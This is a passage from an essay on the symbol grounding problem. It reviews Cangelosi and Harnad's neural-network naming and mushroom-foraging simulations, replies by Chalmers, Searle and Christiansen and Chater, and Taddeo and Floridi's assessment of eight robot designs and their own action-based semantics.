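| Shape named correctly | 97% | 15% |
| "Symmetric" or "asymmetric" correct | 92% | 63% |
| Networks that passed on "symmetric" and "asymmetric" | 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 |

The controls did surprisingly well on the new words, and the hidden units suggest why. Cangelosi and colleagues treated each hidden pattern as a point in a five-dimensional space and measured the distance between two patterns *x* and *y* as

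$$d(x,y) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{5}(x_i - y_i)^2}$$

After sorting, the average pattern for circles was 0.82 from the one for squares, and the average for ellipses was 0.91 from the one for rectangles. The other four pairs were between 1.12 and 1.42 apart. The networks had therefore begun to group symmetric shapes together before they were trained on the word, which Cangelosi and colleagues acknowledge. They report very high statistical significance for the difference between 92% and 63%, but they calculated it from 2,560 naming trials as if these were independent. Each group had only ten networks, and eight passing in one group compared with three in the other is much weaker evidence.

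The same measurements show categorical perception. Learning to sort the shapes raised the average distance between categories from 0.15 before training to 1.14, and reduced the spread within categories from 0.315 to 0.2. Naming changed these figures much less, to 1.16 and 0.172, so the names mainly labelled groups that sorting had already formed.

A second experiment used Harnad's example. The networks learned names for horses, turtles, stripes and spots from images, and then learned from words alone that "horse" and "stripes" make "zebra" and that "turtle" and "spots" make "sportoise". Eight of the ten networks could then name pictures of both new animals and none of the ten controls could, which is better evidence than the result for "symmetric".

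The percentages are less clear. Cangelosi and colleagues report 83% correct for the trained networks and 7% for the controls, but their list of results for each control network averages about 61% for the zebra and 10% for the sportoise. Several controls may have tended to label any input a zebra.

The experiments show that a network can pass on grounding in this way, at least on a very small scale. They don't test the part of Harnad's model that combines symbols. The statement "a circle is symmetric" was represented by two input units turned on together, with nothing to represent "is" or to distinguish subject from predicate. Cangelosi (2006) later extended the method to a simulated robot, which learned basic actions by imitation and then more complex ones from verbal instructions.

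### Learning by experience and by hearsay

Harnad and Cangelosi call learning by trial and error *sensorimotor toil*, and learning from other people's descriptions *symbolic theft*. The theft is usually harmless because the person who passes on the knowledge still has it. *The Adaptive Advantage of Symbolic Theft Over Sensorimotor Toil* (Cangelosi and Harnad, 2000) suggests that language evolved because theft takes so much less effort than toil, and tests the idea in a simulated world of mushrooms.

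The world was a grid of 400 squares with 40 mushrooms. A forager should eat any mushroom with a spotted top and mark the location of any with a dark stalk. If a mushroom had both features, the forager should eat it, mark the location and return later, because more would grow there. The mushrooms' three other features were irrelevant. A small neural network controlled each forager's movements, actions and calls, which were EAT, MARK and RETURN.

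Each generation had 100 foragers. The 20 most successful each had five offspring, which inherited slightly altered versions of their parent's starting weights but nothing the parent had learned. For 200 generations, every forager learned by toil to eat and mark, and to make the matching calls. Over the next ten generations, the foragers had a second stage of life, in which they also had to learn when to return. Toilers learned this from the mushrooms' features. Thieves didn't receive the features and relied on other foragers' calls.

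The best thieves correctly returned to 54.7 mushrooms on average, and the best toilers to 44.1. When Cangelosi and Harnad put equal numbers of both into one population, the thieves replaced the toilers completely in fewer than ten generations.

This result is partly built into the set-up. A toiler has to discover which two of five features matter, while a thief hears only relevant calls. Cangelosi and Harnad do show that hearsay helps when the callers are reliable, but theft might do worse if callers were sometimes mistaken or lied to keep the mushrooms. The score also doesn't show that thieves could recognize the right mushrooms by sight. The experiment with shapes is better evidence on that point, because the networks there had to apply their new words to images.

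Even in the simulation, theft could not entirely replace toil. The calls EAT and MARK were useful because foragers had already learned to connect them with mushrooms and what to do about them. If every forager had learned every call only from other calls, they would have been in the same position as the person with the Chinese dictionary.

### Meaning from the pattern itself

Chalmers thinks Harnad's sensory icons are a plausible way to ground representations internally, but may not be necessary. He thinks a distributed representation could have meaning because of its own structure. This meaning would emerge from the activity of single units, which he compares to the way the laws of heat emerge from the motion of particles that individually have no temperature. Syntax at one level might then be enough for semantics at a higher level.

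The structure is useful because similar things get similar patterns. In the four-animal network, the elephant had the pattern (1, 1, 0, 0), and the output for "heavier than a person" had weights of 1, 0, −1 and 0 and a threshold of 0.5. Suppose a rhinoceros gets the similar pattern (0.9, 1, 0.1, 0). Its weighted sum is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which is above the threshold, so the network correctly classes it as heavy without any training on rhinoceroses. A LISP program given the new label RHINOCEROS could not infer anything about the animal until someone added a fact about it. Chalmers concludes that the pattern, unlike the label, reflects something about what it represents.

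This does not remove the difficulty with internal grounding, which is that other things might be related in the same way. We could read the four patterns as thunder, a siren, a whisper and rustling leaves instead of an elephant, a horse, a dog and a wolf, and the output as "louder than speech", and every answer would still be correct.

This puts Chalmers in a similar position to defenders of symbolic AI who say that symbols get their meaning from their relations to one another. A LISP program could also store relations like the overlaps between these patterns, for example by recording how alike each pair of animals is. Relations inside a system can give it meaning in both kinds of system or in neither, and spreading each representation over many units doesn't change this. Chalmers says that the symbolic reply would bring the two approaches closer together. The important practical difference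 is that a network learns which things are alike, whereas a programmer usually has to write this into a symbolic program.

In *The Failures of Computationalism*, Searle (1993) attacks the comparison with emergent properties such as heat. He agrees that molecules can make water liquid although no molecule is liquid, but says this is because the molecules cause the liquidity. He argues that a program has no causal powers beyond those of the machine that runs it. He adds that a gym full of people could copy the formal pattern of cocaine's effects on the brain without the gym feeling high.

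The argument about causes is a good objection to the idea that a program on paper has a mind. It is less effective against Chalmers, who requires each unit to have its own effect on what the system does. A running network is a physical machine, and its units cause its larger patterns. Neither side has shown whether those causes can produce meaning. Chalmers admits that it is a mystery how meaning could emerge from rules that take no account of it, but points out that the same mystery exists in the brain.

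### Does the observer supply the meaning?

The psychologists Morten Christiansen and Nick Chater argued that neural networks had not escaped the problem. Taddeo and Floridi quote their 1992 claim that a network's content is always "parasitic on our interpretation of that network". Christiansen and Chater (1993), in *Symbol Grounding*, explain that a network's internal patterns reflect the structure of its inputs, which programmers usually prepare, but not what those inputs stand for. If we reinterpret the inputs, the content we see in the patterns changes too, as in the earlier example of the elephant and thunder.

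Harnad replied that this is true of a network on its own, particularly one whose inputs are descriptions. His hybrid receives light or sound from objects themselves, and the complete robot acts on those objects. The robot will pick out cats when it uses CAT whether or not anyone interprets the symbol. He also denied that the basic problem is that symbols have more than one interpretation, because even if only one were possible, it might still exist only in the interpreter's mind.

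I think Harnad is right about the robot. What makes it produce CAT depends on the robot and its surroundings, and would stay the same if everyone who could interpret the symbol disappeared. So Christiansen and Chater's "always" is too strong.

But Harnad's reply doesn't protect the simulations. Instead of sensing mushrooms, the foragers received five ones and zeros that the programmers had assigned to features such as spots. Harnad says this kind of input cannot ground anything. The networks in the shape experiment did better because they worked from images, but the researchers drew the images and supplied the correct names. Taddeo and Floridi's main criticism of the hybrid model is this reliance on outside help. They also think Harnad's reply makes his proposal either too general to be interesting or fully open to Christiansen and Chater's objection.

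Robots have since come closer to what Harnad described. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which are trained on images, language, the state of the robot's body and its movements. Their inputs include readings from real sensors, although people still choose many of the tasks they learn.

Harnad accepted that grounding is not the same as meaning. Searle replied that if grounding isn't content, it is irrelevant to the study of the mind. In his answer to Searle, Harnad wondered whether grounded symbols have only a stronger form of derived meaning, and said that neither logic nor evidence could settle the question. This is a large concession, because his theory was meant to make meaning intrinsic. Grounding is still relevant to reference, because a theory of the mind has to explain how people pick out the things they refer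 to, such as cats.

Reference has its own difficulty, which Christiansen and Chater call the problem of error. Suppose someone's symbol PERSON is activated when a person is present, but also by some patterns of shadow at night. We would call the response to shadows a mistake. But if the symbol's content is whatever activates it, PERSON means "person or pattern of shadows", and the response is not a mistake.

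One answer is that a symbol's content is fixed during learning, when a teacher corrects errors. But if none of the training examples included misleading shadows, they fit "person or pattern of shadows" as well as "person". Another answer is that only good viewing conditions count. Christiansen and Chater reply that we call daylight good because we have already decided that the symbol is for detecting people. Night would be better for detecting people or patterns of shadow.

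Harnad again used the example of mushrooms in his answer. He imagined people who live on mushrooms, some of which are mildly poisonous. They learn to call the poisonous ones "toadstools" because eating one makes them sick. The features they use to tell the two kinds apart may fail when they move to another region, but they will find out. They make a mistake whenever they eat a toadstool or go hungry beside edible mushrooms. Harnad says psychology doesn't need to know what mushrooms "really" are beyond this.

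This is his best reply, because getting sick does not depend on an observer's interpretation. But it also changes the theory. Icons and categorical representations don't provide a standard of correctness for a filter or a name. That standard now comes from the risk that the creature using them will be poisoned or starve. The reply also works better for "toadstool" than for "person", since mistaking a shadow for a person may have no consequences. In Cangelosi and Harnad's simulation, mistakes reduced a forager's chance of having offspring, but the programmers chose how to score them. They also trained the network on the correct action, so it never had to learn from being poisoned that it had eaten the wrong mushroom.

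## Taddeo and Floridi's review of eight proposed solutions

By 2005, Harnad's hybrid was one of many designs for a robot whose symbols would mean something to the robot itself. Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight of these designs, including Harnad's, and concluded that in all eight somebody had supplied the meanings and the robot had not worked them out for itself. They chose proposals that were influential or typical of a line of research, so their conclusion covers the main approaches from the first fifteen years of work on the problem, but it doesn't rule out that another design could succeed.

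### The zero semantical commitment condition

The test they used is the *zero semantical commitment condition*, which has three clauses:

- The agent may not start with any meanings already installed.
- Nobody who already understands symbols may supply the agent with meanings from outside.
- The agent may have capacities of its own, such as the ability to compute, perceive, move and learn, as long as these are not themselves semantic.

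A robot could meet this condition if it had a camera and a program for measuring how much two images differ. It would fail if its memory paired "red" with a range of wavelengths, because whoever wrote that entry had already decided what "red" means. Even an accurate entry doesn't explain how a symbol's meaning can belong to the system that uses it, which was Harnad's question.

Taddeo and Floridi say that the proposals that fail the condition may still work on real robots and be interesting as theory. They fail only as solutions to the symbol grounding problem, because they take for granted what they were meant to explain. Cohen and Beal (1999), in *Natural Semantics for a Mobile Robot*, give the example of programs for medical diagnosis. "Stiff neck" and "headache" mean almost nothing to such a program, but this doesn't matter if it prints "meningitis" at the right times. The practical drawback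 they see is that people have to check whether the program's conclusions make sense, because the program can't do this without knowing what they mean. They also wondered whether the world had enough engineers to build a program of this kind that understood as much as a person does.

### Where a network's categories come from

Harnad's proposal is the first of three that Taddeo and Floridi call *representationalist*, because the robot's own categories serve as the meanings of its symbols. To test it, they imagine a robot, PERC, that starts with no meanings. Its neural networks can turn video from its camera into Harnad's icons. So far it meets the condition. PERC then has to find what its icons of horses, dogs and cows have in common and form a category such as "quadruped animal". Taddeo and Floridi ask where that category comes from.

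If the training is supervised, the meaning comes from the trainer, who picks the images and decides which answers are right. Taddeo and Floridi make the same objection to Harnad and Cangelosi's experiments with shapes, where the people who trained the networks already knew what a circle was.

Unsupervised training is a harder case, because nobody provides the right answers. Suppose a network receives two numbers for each animal, one for leg length and one for whiteness. A brown horse is (0.9, 0.1), a white horse is (0.9, 0.9), a brown dachshund is (0.1, 0.1) and a white dachshund is (0.1, 0.9). The network has two output units. For each animal, the unit whose weights are closest to the animal's numbers wins, and its weights move slightly towards those numbers. Over time, each unit's weights settle in the middle of a group.

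The four animals form a square, so dividing them into horses and dachshunds is exactly as good as dividing them into brown and white. We can measure how good a division is by adding up the squared distances from each animal to the middle of its group, where a smaller total is better. If we halve the numbers for whiteness, as if the camera were less sensitive to colour, the total is 0.16 for horses and dachshunds and 0.64 for brown and white, so the division by species is better. If we halve the numbers for leg length instead, the division by colour is better.

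Taddeo and Floridi argue that unsupervised networks always need built-in biases of this sort, and that because a supervisor has to supply them, the categories still come from outside. This is convincing if the supervisor set the scale to produce a category for horses. But every camera is more sensitive to some differences than to others, so it would lead to some grouping even if nobody had adjusted it with horses in mind. That sensitivity looks like a perceptual capacity, which the condition allows.

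Harnad took roughly this view in 1993. He called it a mistake to assign semantics to a feature detector, and he thought evolution might have tuned some of our detectors, such as one for stripes, before we are born. He and Taddeo and Floridi disagree about whether a bias towards certain categories is already a meaning. Taddeo and Floridi say it is because a supervisor puts it there, but that reason wouldn't apply to a bias nobody chose.

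They also point out that someone has to check whether the groups an unsupervised network finds make sense. This is their weakest argument about networks, because checking a finished network doesn't change its groups. The check matters only if people discard networks until they get groups they like, since they would then be using their own categories to select the result.

A defender of Harnad might reply that PERC doesn't need a general category. Taddeo and Floridi compare this reply to George Berkeley's criticism of John Locke. Locke held that a general word such as "horse" stands for an abstract idea, which the mind forms by keeping what its ideas of particular horses have in common. Harnad's categorical representations resemble these abstract ideas. Berkeley objected that every idea of a horse is an idea of one horse, with a particular colour and size. In his view, people think about horses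 in general by letting one such idea stand for the others. PERC could likewise store a single icon of a horse and apply the name to whatever resembles it.

Taddeo and Floridi respond with three questions. How did PERC group the horses into a class before it had a concept of a horse? Why does this particular horse represent the others? And if that horse is white, how does PERC determine that having four legs matters but being white doesn't?

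The network with two output units suggests an answer to the first two questions. The group of horses forms as the weights change, so nobody has to collect it in advance, and the most typical horse is the one nearest the middle of the group. The question about whiteness is harder. The answer depends on how much whiteness counts in measuring resemblance, and this is also true if the robot stores a list of common features. Seeing horses of other colours would help with whiteness, but any finite set of examples fits more than one category, as Christiansen and Chater argued with their example of people and shadows.

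Taddeo and Floridi discuss only supervised and unsupervised training. Many large networks now learn mostly by *self-supervised* training, in which a program hides part of the data and the network predicts it. For example, a robot could learn to predict the next frame of its own video. When the frame arrives, the difference between the predicted and actual brightness of each point provides the error for backpropagation, so nobody has to label the frame. The argument about labels, which is the most convincing of the three, therefore doesn't apply to self-supervised training.

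The argument about biases still applies, as is easy to see in *contrastive* training. A program makes two altered copies of each photograph, perhaps by cropping one and turning the other grey, and the network learns to give both copies nearly the same pattern. An engineer who turns photographs grey has decided that colour doesn't matter, which settles the question about the white horse. Predicting the next frame doesn't require a list of differences to ignore, but an engineer still designs the network and usually chooses the videos. The videos also reflect human interests, because people tend to film things they have words for. A robot that recorded whatever was in front of it would get less help of this kind.

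Self-supervised training also doesn't name the network's patterns. If a person names them afterwards, this reintroduces some supervision, but the person may only be labelling groups that the network has already formed. Taddeo and Floridi's case against networks is therefore weaker than it was in 2005, and now depends mostly on whether every bias counts as a meaning.

### Tasks, rewards and fitness formulas

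Mayo (2003), in *Symbol grounding and its implications for artificial intelligence*, observes that a robot could divide its continuous sensory data into categories in an almost infinite number of ways. As Taddeo and Floridi describe his proposal, the robot's task narrows the choice. A robot that gathers mushrooms for a kitchen needs to separate edible ones from poisonous ones, while one that gathers them for a painter can sort them by colour.

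In Mayo's model, each task has its own set of symbols, and a robot can form abstract concepts where the sets overlap. The word "victory" occurs in chess, tennis, war and love, and its general meaning comes from what these uses share. Taddeo and Floridi accept that this handles abstract words better than Harnad's model. They object that the tasks and the standards for doing them well are already meaningful, and that Mayo doesn't expect the robot to work them out. Mayo also offers an objective criterion for deciding when a robot's symbols are grounded well enough for it to understand them, but this wouldn't explain where the robot's tasks came from.

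Ron Sun's proposal goes further because it is meant to let meaning arise from the agent's own interactions with the world. In *Papers available*, an announcement of several of his articles, Sun (2000) says that agents form concepts through their senses and movements, in connection with their goals and actions. Following the philosopher Martin Heidegger, he holds that a representation stands for the use an agent can make of an object rather than for the object itself.

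Sun's agents learn at two levels. At the lower level, an agent discovers by trial and error which actions work, without representing anything explicitly. At the upper, symbolic level, it turns successful behaviour into explicit rules, checks them against its goals and extends the best ones to new situations. Sun built this into a program called CLARION. Three layers of its networks estimate the values of possible actions, and a fourth compares the values, chooses the best action and adds a rule to the upper level. Sun reports that the program's learning resembled people's in several respects when both navigated a minefield.

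CLARION learns the values of actions by a method called *Q-learning*. *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the agent's estimate of how well things will go if it takes action *a* in state *s*. After each step, the method adjusts the estimate:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right]$$

Here *r* is the reward the agent has just received and *s′* is the state it has reached. The learning rate α controls how far the estimate moves, and γ, usually a little below 1, makes distant rewards count for less.

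For example, a robot might be in a corridor of three squares. The programmer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the right-hand square, where the run ends. All the estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 0.9. The first time the robot moves right from the middle square, its estimate for that move becomes 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The next time it moves right from the left-hand square, it receives no reward, but the best move from the middle square now has an estimate of 0.5, so the estimate for moving right from the left-hand square becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The value spreads backwards from the reward in this way until the robot heads right from anywhere in the corridor.

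If the programmer had put the reward at the left-hand end, the same robot in the same corridor would have learned to go left. Taddeo and Floridi base their verdict on the programmer's role. The programmer decides what counts as a task, a goal, a success or a failure, so any meaning the states acquire for CLARION depends on those choices.

Cohen and Beal had made a similar complaint in 1999. They thought a system that learns from rewards could have at least rudimentary meanings of its own, because it learns for itself what each state is worth. But they found it ironic that researchers kept adjusting the rewards until the system learned the values the researchers wanted. They objected to how people use rewards, while Taddeo and Floridi reject any reward that a programmer defines.

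Taddeo and Floridi add that Q-learning works only if there are not too many states and actions, and that a game like Go is already too complex for it. This point has dated, since DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in 2016, and a 2017 version learned without any human games. These programs didn't use Q-learning, but they learned from winning and losing. They handled the number of positions by using a neural network to estimate the value of positions it had never seen. The main objection still holds, because the programmers supplied the rules of Go and the definition of winning.

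The first of Sun's two answers is that an agent's most basic *intentionality*, the property of being directed at something, is already present in its unreflective dealings with things, before it represents them. Taddeo and Floridi reply that he doesn't explain how even primitive intentionality could arise from such dealings, so he has moved the problem to an earlier stage.

Sun also suggests that agents could evolve this capacity through genetic algorithms. A programmer starts with a population of varied agents, scores each one with a *fitness formula*, and builds the next generation from those with the highest scores. Taddeo and Floridi object that the programmer takes the place of natural selection. The programmer chooses the variants, the environment and the formula, and could pick a formula that favours agents with the traits Sun wants. Any resulting intentionality would reflect the programmer's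 purposes.

This is a good objection to fitness formulas, but it doesn't apply equally to everything called artificial evolution. A programmer can leave out the formula and let self-copying programs compete for memory, so that the most successful copiers become common. Someone still has to design the world in which the programs compete, but the designer doesn't have to decide which behaviour is good, and the objection to the fitness formula was that someone did.

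### Robots that sort their own experience

Taddeo and Floridi call three other proposals *semi-representationalist*. These also rely on representations, but they borrow ideas from robots whose designers concentrated on behaviour.

A robot in a changing world must learn concepts gradually. Paul Davidsson doubted that most neural networks could do this, because their structure is fixed. He proposed giving each concept separate parts for separate purposes. The concept of a window would include the word "window", a three-dimensional model for recognizing windows, and general knowledge, such as that windows let in light and that people can open them. When the robot's vision system matched an object to the model, the robot could use everything it knew about windows.

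Davidsson agreed that a robot should learn its models instead of having them programmed in, and he suggested two ways. The robot could learn from examples that a person had already classified, which has the same fault as supervised training. Or it could form its own categories by observation. But Taddeo and Floridi say that the programmer still selects the descriptions the robot will sort, and so decides in advance which features are significant.

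Paul Vogt's proposal uses a different definition of a symbol, which he took from the philosopher Charles Peirce. On this definition, a symbol consists of a form, a meaning and a referent, joined in what Vogt calls the semiotic triangle. *The physical symbol grounding problem* (Vogt, 2002) treats a symbol as a connection between an agent's surroundings and what the agent senses and does. Every such symbol has a referent by definition, so it can't be ungrounded.

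Taddeo and Floridi object that a string of ones and zeros has a meaning and a referent only for someone who can interpret it, and that Peirce thought so too. A robot without any meanings isn't yet an interpreter. They are right that a definition can't give the robot's symbols meaning, but Vogt didn't think it could. Vogt (2001) describes an earlier experiment in *Symbol grounding in communicative mobile robots* and writes that the robot still has to construct the relation between form, meaning and referent, and that this remains hard.

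The experiment used two LEGO robots and four lights at different heights. Each robot had four light sensors, each at the same height as one of the lights. The robots began without any words or categories, and they developed both by playing a *guessing game*:

1. Each robot turns on the spot and records the readings of its sensors. Every peak in the readings should correspond to a light.
2. For each peak, the robot divides the highest reading of each sensor by the highest reading of all. Readings of 40, 200, 60 and 20 become (0.2, 1, 0.3, 0.1).
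3. The speaker picks a light and looks for a category that covers it and none of the other lights in view. If it has no such category, it creates new ones for later games.
4. The speaker says its best word for the category, or sometimes invents one, such as "tyfo". The hearer looks up the word and guesses which light the speaker meant.
5. Both robots find out whether they had the same light in mind. If so, they strengthen their links between the word and their categories and weaken competing links. If not, they weaken the links they used, and the hearer tries the word on another light.

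Vogt recorded the readings from 1,000 games and then ran the rest on a computer, in ten runs of 10,000 games each. Guessing at random would have succeeded 23.5% of the time. The robots didn't always detect the same lights, which limited success to about 79.5%, and by the end they had almost reached that limit. Their categories varied a lot from game to game because the lights looked different from different places. But the words were fairly stable, and each common word almost always named a single light.

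Vogt concluded that the robots had solved the symbol grounding problem in this simple setting. Taddeo and Floridi answer that the game only shows how two robots can come to share a vocabulary that is already grounded. They add that if one person can't learn Chinese from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary, putting several such people together won't help. This comparison doesn't fit the experiment very well, because Vogt's robots had lights to look at as well as words, and they formed their categories from sensor readings.

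The last step of the game gives a better reason for the same verdict. Vogt tried and failed to make the robots find out for themselves whether they had picked the same light, so he assumed that they could. In practice, the computer compared their two sets of numbers. Each sensor was level with one light, so the position of the 1 in a set identified the light. The robots could invent words and adopt unfamiliar ones without this comparison, but whether they then strengthened or weakened the link between a word and a category depended on outside information about reference.

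Taddeo and Floridi also quote Vogt's reply to critics who said that the meanings were only in the designer's head. Vogt said he would assume robots use their symbols meaningfully once they can construct them. Taddeo and Floridi point out that this assumption may be reasonable for someone building robots, but that it takes for granted what a solution has to show.

Michael Rosenstein and Paul Cohen tried to avoid this kind of help by having a robot categorize its experience by how it unfolds over time. The robot measures its distance from an object at regular intervals, so a reading of 2,000 millimetres followed by one of 2,015 means it is moving away. It compares each new series of readings with stored series, finds the closest match, and predicts what will happen next. In simulations of agents that pursued or avoided one another, 100 encounters fell into six typical patterns. Rosenstein and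 Cohen gave these patterns names such as "chase", "contact" and "escape", but for the robot, a pattern's meaning is the outcome it predicts.

Taddeo and Floridi argue that the graph presupposes meaning, because plotting time along one axis and distance along the other is a human convention that a programmer has to supply. This is the least convincing of their eight verdicts. The robot can compare its lists of numbers by subtraction without reading a graph, and the condition allows that sort of computational capacity. The names of the patterns do come from people, but the predictions would be right or wrong without them. For example, if the robot predicts contact and the object moves away, it has made a mistake.

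Cohen and Beal used similar methods on a real robot. They gave it a few small programs for moving, turning and using its gripper, and it recorded about 40 sensor values ten times a second. Statistical procedures then found recurring sequences, some of which corresponded to bumping into a wall or grasping a cup. The robot could turn such sequences into steps of a plan. Their answer to the worry about goals that programmers choose was to give the robot a drive to explore whatever it hadn't done recently or didn't recognize. They described the goals this drive selected as "Its goals, not ours", and the robot built a plan for one of them.

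A robot of this kind can also detect that a plan has failed. If it tries to approach an object but turns its wheels in opposite directions, it spins on the spot and can tell, without being told, that it isn't getting any closer. Taddeo and Floridi would presumably object that the robot's curiosity came from the programmers. But an instruction to look for whatever is unfamiliar doesn't mention walls or cups, so it depends much less on the programmers' own categories than a reward for reaching a particular square does.

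Cohen and Beal admit that the robot hadn't learned much. It had learned how its sensors would react when it drove into a wall, but it had no concept of a wall, or of one thing acting on another. To get further, they were giving it a bias that human infants seem to have, toward treating a pattern as a single object if it stays the same while its surroundings change. Installing that bias comes closer to breaking the rule against innate meanings than installing curiosity does.

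### Doing without representations

The last group of proposals goes back to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued around 1990 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require symbolic representations. According to his *physical grounding hypothesis*, such behaviour can come from direct connections between a robot's senses and its movements, as long as the robot has a body and acts in a changing environment. He built robots in layers, with no symbols to ground. One layer might make a robot turn away from obstacles while another makes it wander, and neither needs a stored map of the room.

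Taddeo and Floridi reply that this only postpones the problem. A robot can avoid furniture without symbols, but it will need symbols as soon as it has to learn even a very simple language. They examine two *non-representationalist* attempts, as they call them, to have such robots learn a language.

Aude Billard and Kerstin Dautenhahn simulated nine robots in the same surroundings. One was a teacher with a complete vocabulary for coloured patches and their distance and direction from a home point. The other eight began with no words and learned by imitating the teacher. Each had a memory network called DRAMA, which linked the teacher's signals to whatever the learner was sensing and doing at the time. Billard and Dautenhahn concluded that behaviour matters as much as thought for solving the symbol grounding problem.

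Taddeo and Floridi think this proposal begs the question three times, because DRAMA is built into the learners, the learners receive a finished language from outside, and nothing explains how the teacher came to understand that language. The objection to DRAMA is doubtful, since a memory that links things that happen together isn't about any of them. The other two objections are much stronger, because if a learner's word for a red patch is meaningful only because the teacher's word was, the teacher's word must have got its meaning in some other way, which the proposal doesn't explain.

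An earlier experiment by Billard and Gillian Hayes, which Vogt describes, gives some idea of how much a teacher contributes. Their student robot learned from a teacher robot with a preprogrammed vocabulary and needed only about 70 examples, while Vogt's robots had to invent their own words and needed about 1,000 games to do well. The comparison is inexact because the tasks and robots were different.

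Paulina Varshavskaya worked with Kismet, a robotic head at MIT with cameras, a microphone and an expressive face. In her view, language is a tool for getting things done through other people, not a system of names for objects. Kismet has internal quantities called drives, such as its level of engagement with its surroundings, and it acts to keep them within certain limits. Its speech begins as a kind of babbling. To teach it the word "green", a trainer holds up a green object, says "green", and then hides the object. The trainer shows the object again only if Kismet looks for it and makes a sound like "green".

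Varshavskaya modelled this on how children learn to talk. Taddeo and Floridi answer that a theory of children's learning can assume an inborn readiness for language, an existing language and a community that speaks it, but a solution to the symbol grounding problem can't assume these for a robot. Kismet started with a built-in system for babbling, and its trainer had already connected "green" with green things. They conclude that teaching Kismet the word isn't very different from loading a table of words and their meanings into its memory.

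This is a slight overstatement, because a table would work without a camera, whereas Kismet has to connect the sound with what it sees. But the trainer still chooses which sound goes with which object and decides when Kismet is right, so the proposal does break the rule against supplying meanings from outside.

Taddeo and Floridi have a separate objection to doing without representations. They say that Kismet would use "green" as a proper name for the one object it had seen, as someone might call a black dog "Blackie", and would pick out only that object when shown several green things. They report no test of this, and a lack of stored representations does not by itself imply it. A thermostat turns on the furnace in any cold room without representing a category of cold rooms. If Kismet's response depended on colour alone, it would make the same sound for a green cup as for a green ball. It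 remains unclear whether this would be enough to give Kismet the category "green".

| Proposal | Where the meaning should come from | Where Taddeo and Floridi find it presupposed |
|---|---|---|
| Harnad | Categories learned from sensory icons | Labels, biases and outside checks |
| Mayo | Categories that suit a task | The task and its standards |
| Sun | Trial and error in pursuit of goals | Rewards, inborn intentionality and fitness formulas |
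| Davidsson | Models for recognizing objects | Descriptions and examples that people select |
| Vogt | Naming games between robots | An interpreter, and symbols that are already grounded |
| Rosenstein and Cohen | Predictions from patterns over time | The conventions of a graph |
| Billard and Dautenhahn | Imitation of a teacher | DRAMA, and a teacher who knows the language |
| Varshavskaya | Using words to get things done | Built-in babbling and the trainer's words |

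### What a solution would have to combine

Taddeo and Floridi draw a positive lesson from these failures as well. A solution can't simply assume that a robot is able to form meaningful representations, but they think that without representations a robot couldn't form even the simplest abstract category. They list seven features that a solution must combine:

1. It grounds symbols from the bottom up, starting with sensing and movement.
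2. It also works from the top down, so that grounded symbols and the robot's dealings with the world can adjust to each other.
3. The agent can form representations of some kind.
4. It can form categories and abstractions.
5. It can communicate with other agents, so that they ground their symbols together over time.
6. All these abilities develop through evolution.
7. Nothing in the first six breaks the zero semantical commitment condition.

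The requirement of communication comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument against a private language. If only one agent ever used a word and nothing else could correct that agent, whatever use seemed right to it would be right, and the word would lack a standard of correct use, which other speakers can provide.

Several of the eight proposals have most of these features. Sun's has learning in both directions and at least a suggestion of evolution, and Vogt's has robots that communicate. Adding the last feature to the others is difficult because the agents must learn from one another without any of them starting as a teacher who already knows what the words mean, and they must evolve without a programmer deciding what counts as success. Taddeo and Floridi left open whether this is possible even in principle.

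## Whether meaning can be built from nothing semantic

Two years after their review, Taddeo and Floridi proposed their own design in *A Praxical Solution of the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2007). They argue that their robot's symbols come to mean something to it, even though it starts with no meanings and receives none from outside. They use "praxical" to describe the practical interactions with the world through which an agent gains knowledge before it has any theory.

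### Meanings as states of the robot

The design rests on a theory that Taddeo and Floridi call *action-based semantics*. When a robot turns left, the movement puts part of the robot into a particular internal state. On this theory, such states are the robot's first meanings, and a symbol linked to one of them indirectly names the action that produced it. Because moving is enough to produce the state, the robot doesn't have to sort camera images into categories, which is where they thought Harnad's design went wrong.

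The meaning does not depend on the robot's purpose. If the robot turns left to avoid a chair, the meaning comes from turning left, not from avoiding the chair. The same is true if it turns at random or by mistake. Taddeo and Floridi need meaning to be independent of purpose because they had objected to other designs in which a programmer chose the robot's tasks or rewards. They accept that behaviour can be directed at a goal without involving meaning, and give the example of sunflowers, which follow the sun by purely chemical means.

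They also distinguish their theory from Wittgenstein's later view that the meaning of a word is its use among speakers. In his example, a builder calls out "slab" and an assistant brings one. The meaning of "slab" depends on a practice the two share. In action-based semantics, by contrast, a robot that has never met another robot can have meanings.

The robot consists of two machines. The first moves around and senses its surroundings. The second works only on the states of the first, and has a supply of unused symbols and a memory. If *e* is an interaction with the surroundings, the first machine's state is *S* = *f*(*e*), and the second machine gives that state the symbol *g*(*S*) = *g*(*f*(*e*)).

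Both steps lose detail. *Level of abstraction* is Taddeo and Floridi's term for how finely a machine registers things. Their example is FOTOC, a robot that moves around a laboratory with light sensors on its sides. In FOTOC, a machine's level of abstraction depends on how it is built. Suppose the first machine registers the direction of a turn but not the angle, with −1 for left, 0 for straight ahead and 1 for right, and the second machine reads only the square of that number.

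| Movement | State of first machine | Second machine reads | Symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left 30° | −1 | 1 | G1 (new) |
| Left 15° | −1 | 1 | G1 (from memory) |
| Straight ahead | 0 | 0 | G2 (new) |
| Right 30° | 1 | 1 | G1 (from memory) |

Each time the second machine reads a state, it searches its memory for a state it can't distinguish from the new one. If it finds none, it stores the new state with an unused symbol, following what Taddeo and Floridi call the *storing rule*. If it finds a match, it produces the symbol stored with that match, following the *performing rule*.

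G1 therefore covers every turn, and Taddeo and Floridi say it has the general meaning "turning". The robot didn't have to compare turns to find what they had in common, because its second machine never registered the differences. In 2005, Taddeo and Floridi had asked where a robot could get a category such as "quadruped animal". FOTOC gets its much simpler category because its hardware is too coarse to tell one turn from another.

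Taddeo and Floridi then look for places where meaning might have entered unnoticed. The loss of detail is mechanical, and the storing rule doesn't require the robot to judge what is worth storing. The performing rule is more suspicious, because somebody seems to have decided that the robot should always use the same symbol for the same state. So they try to explain how robots could acquire this rule for themselves.

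### From one robot to a population

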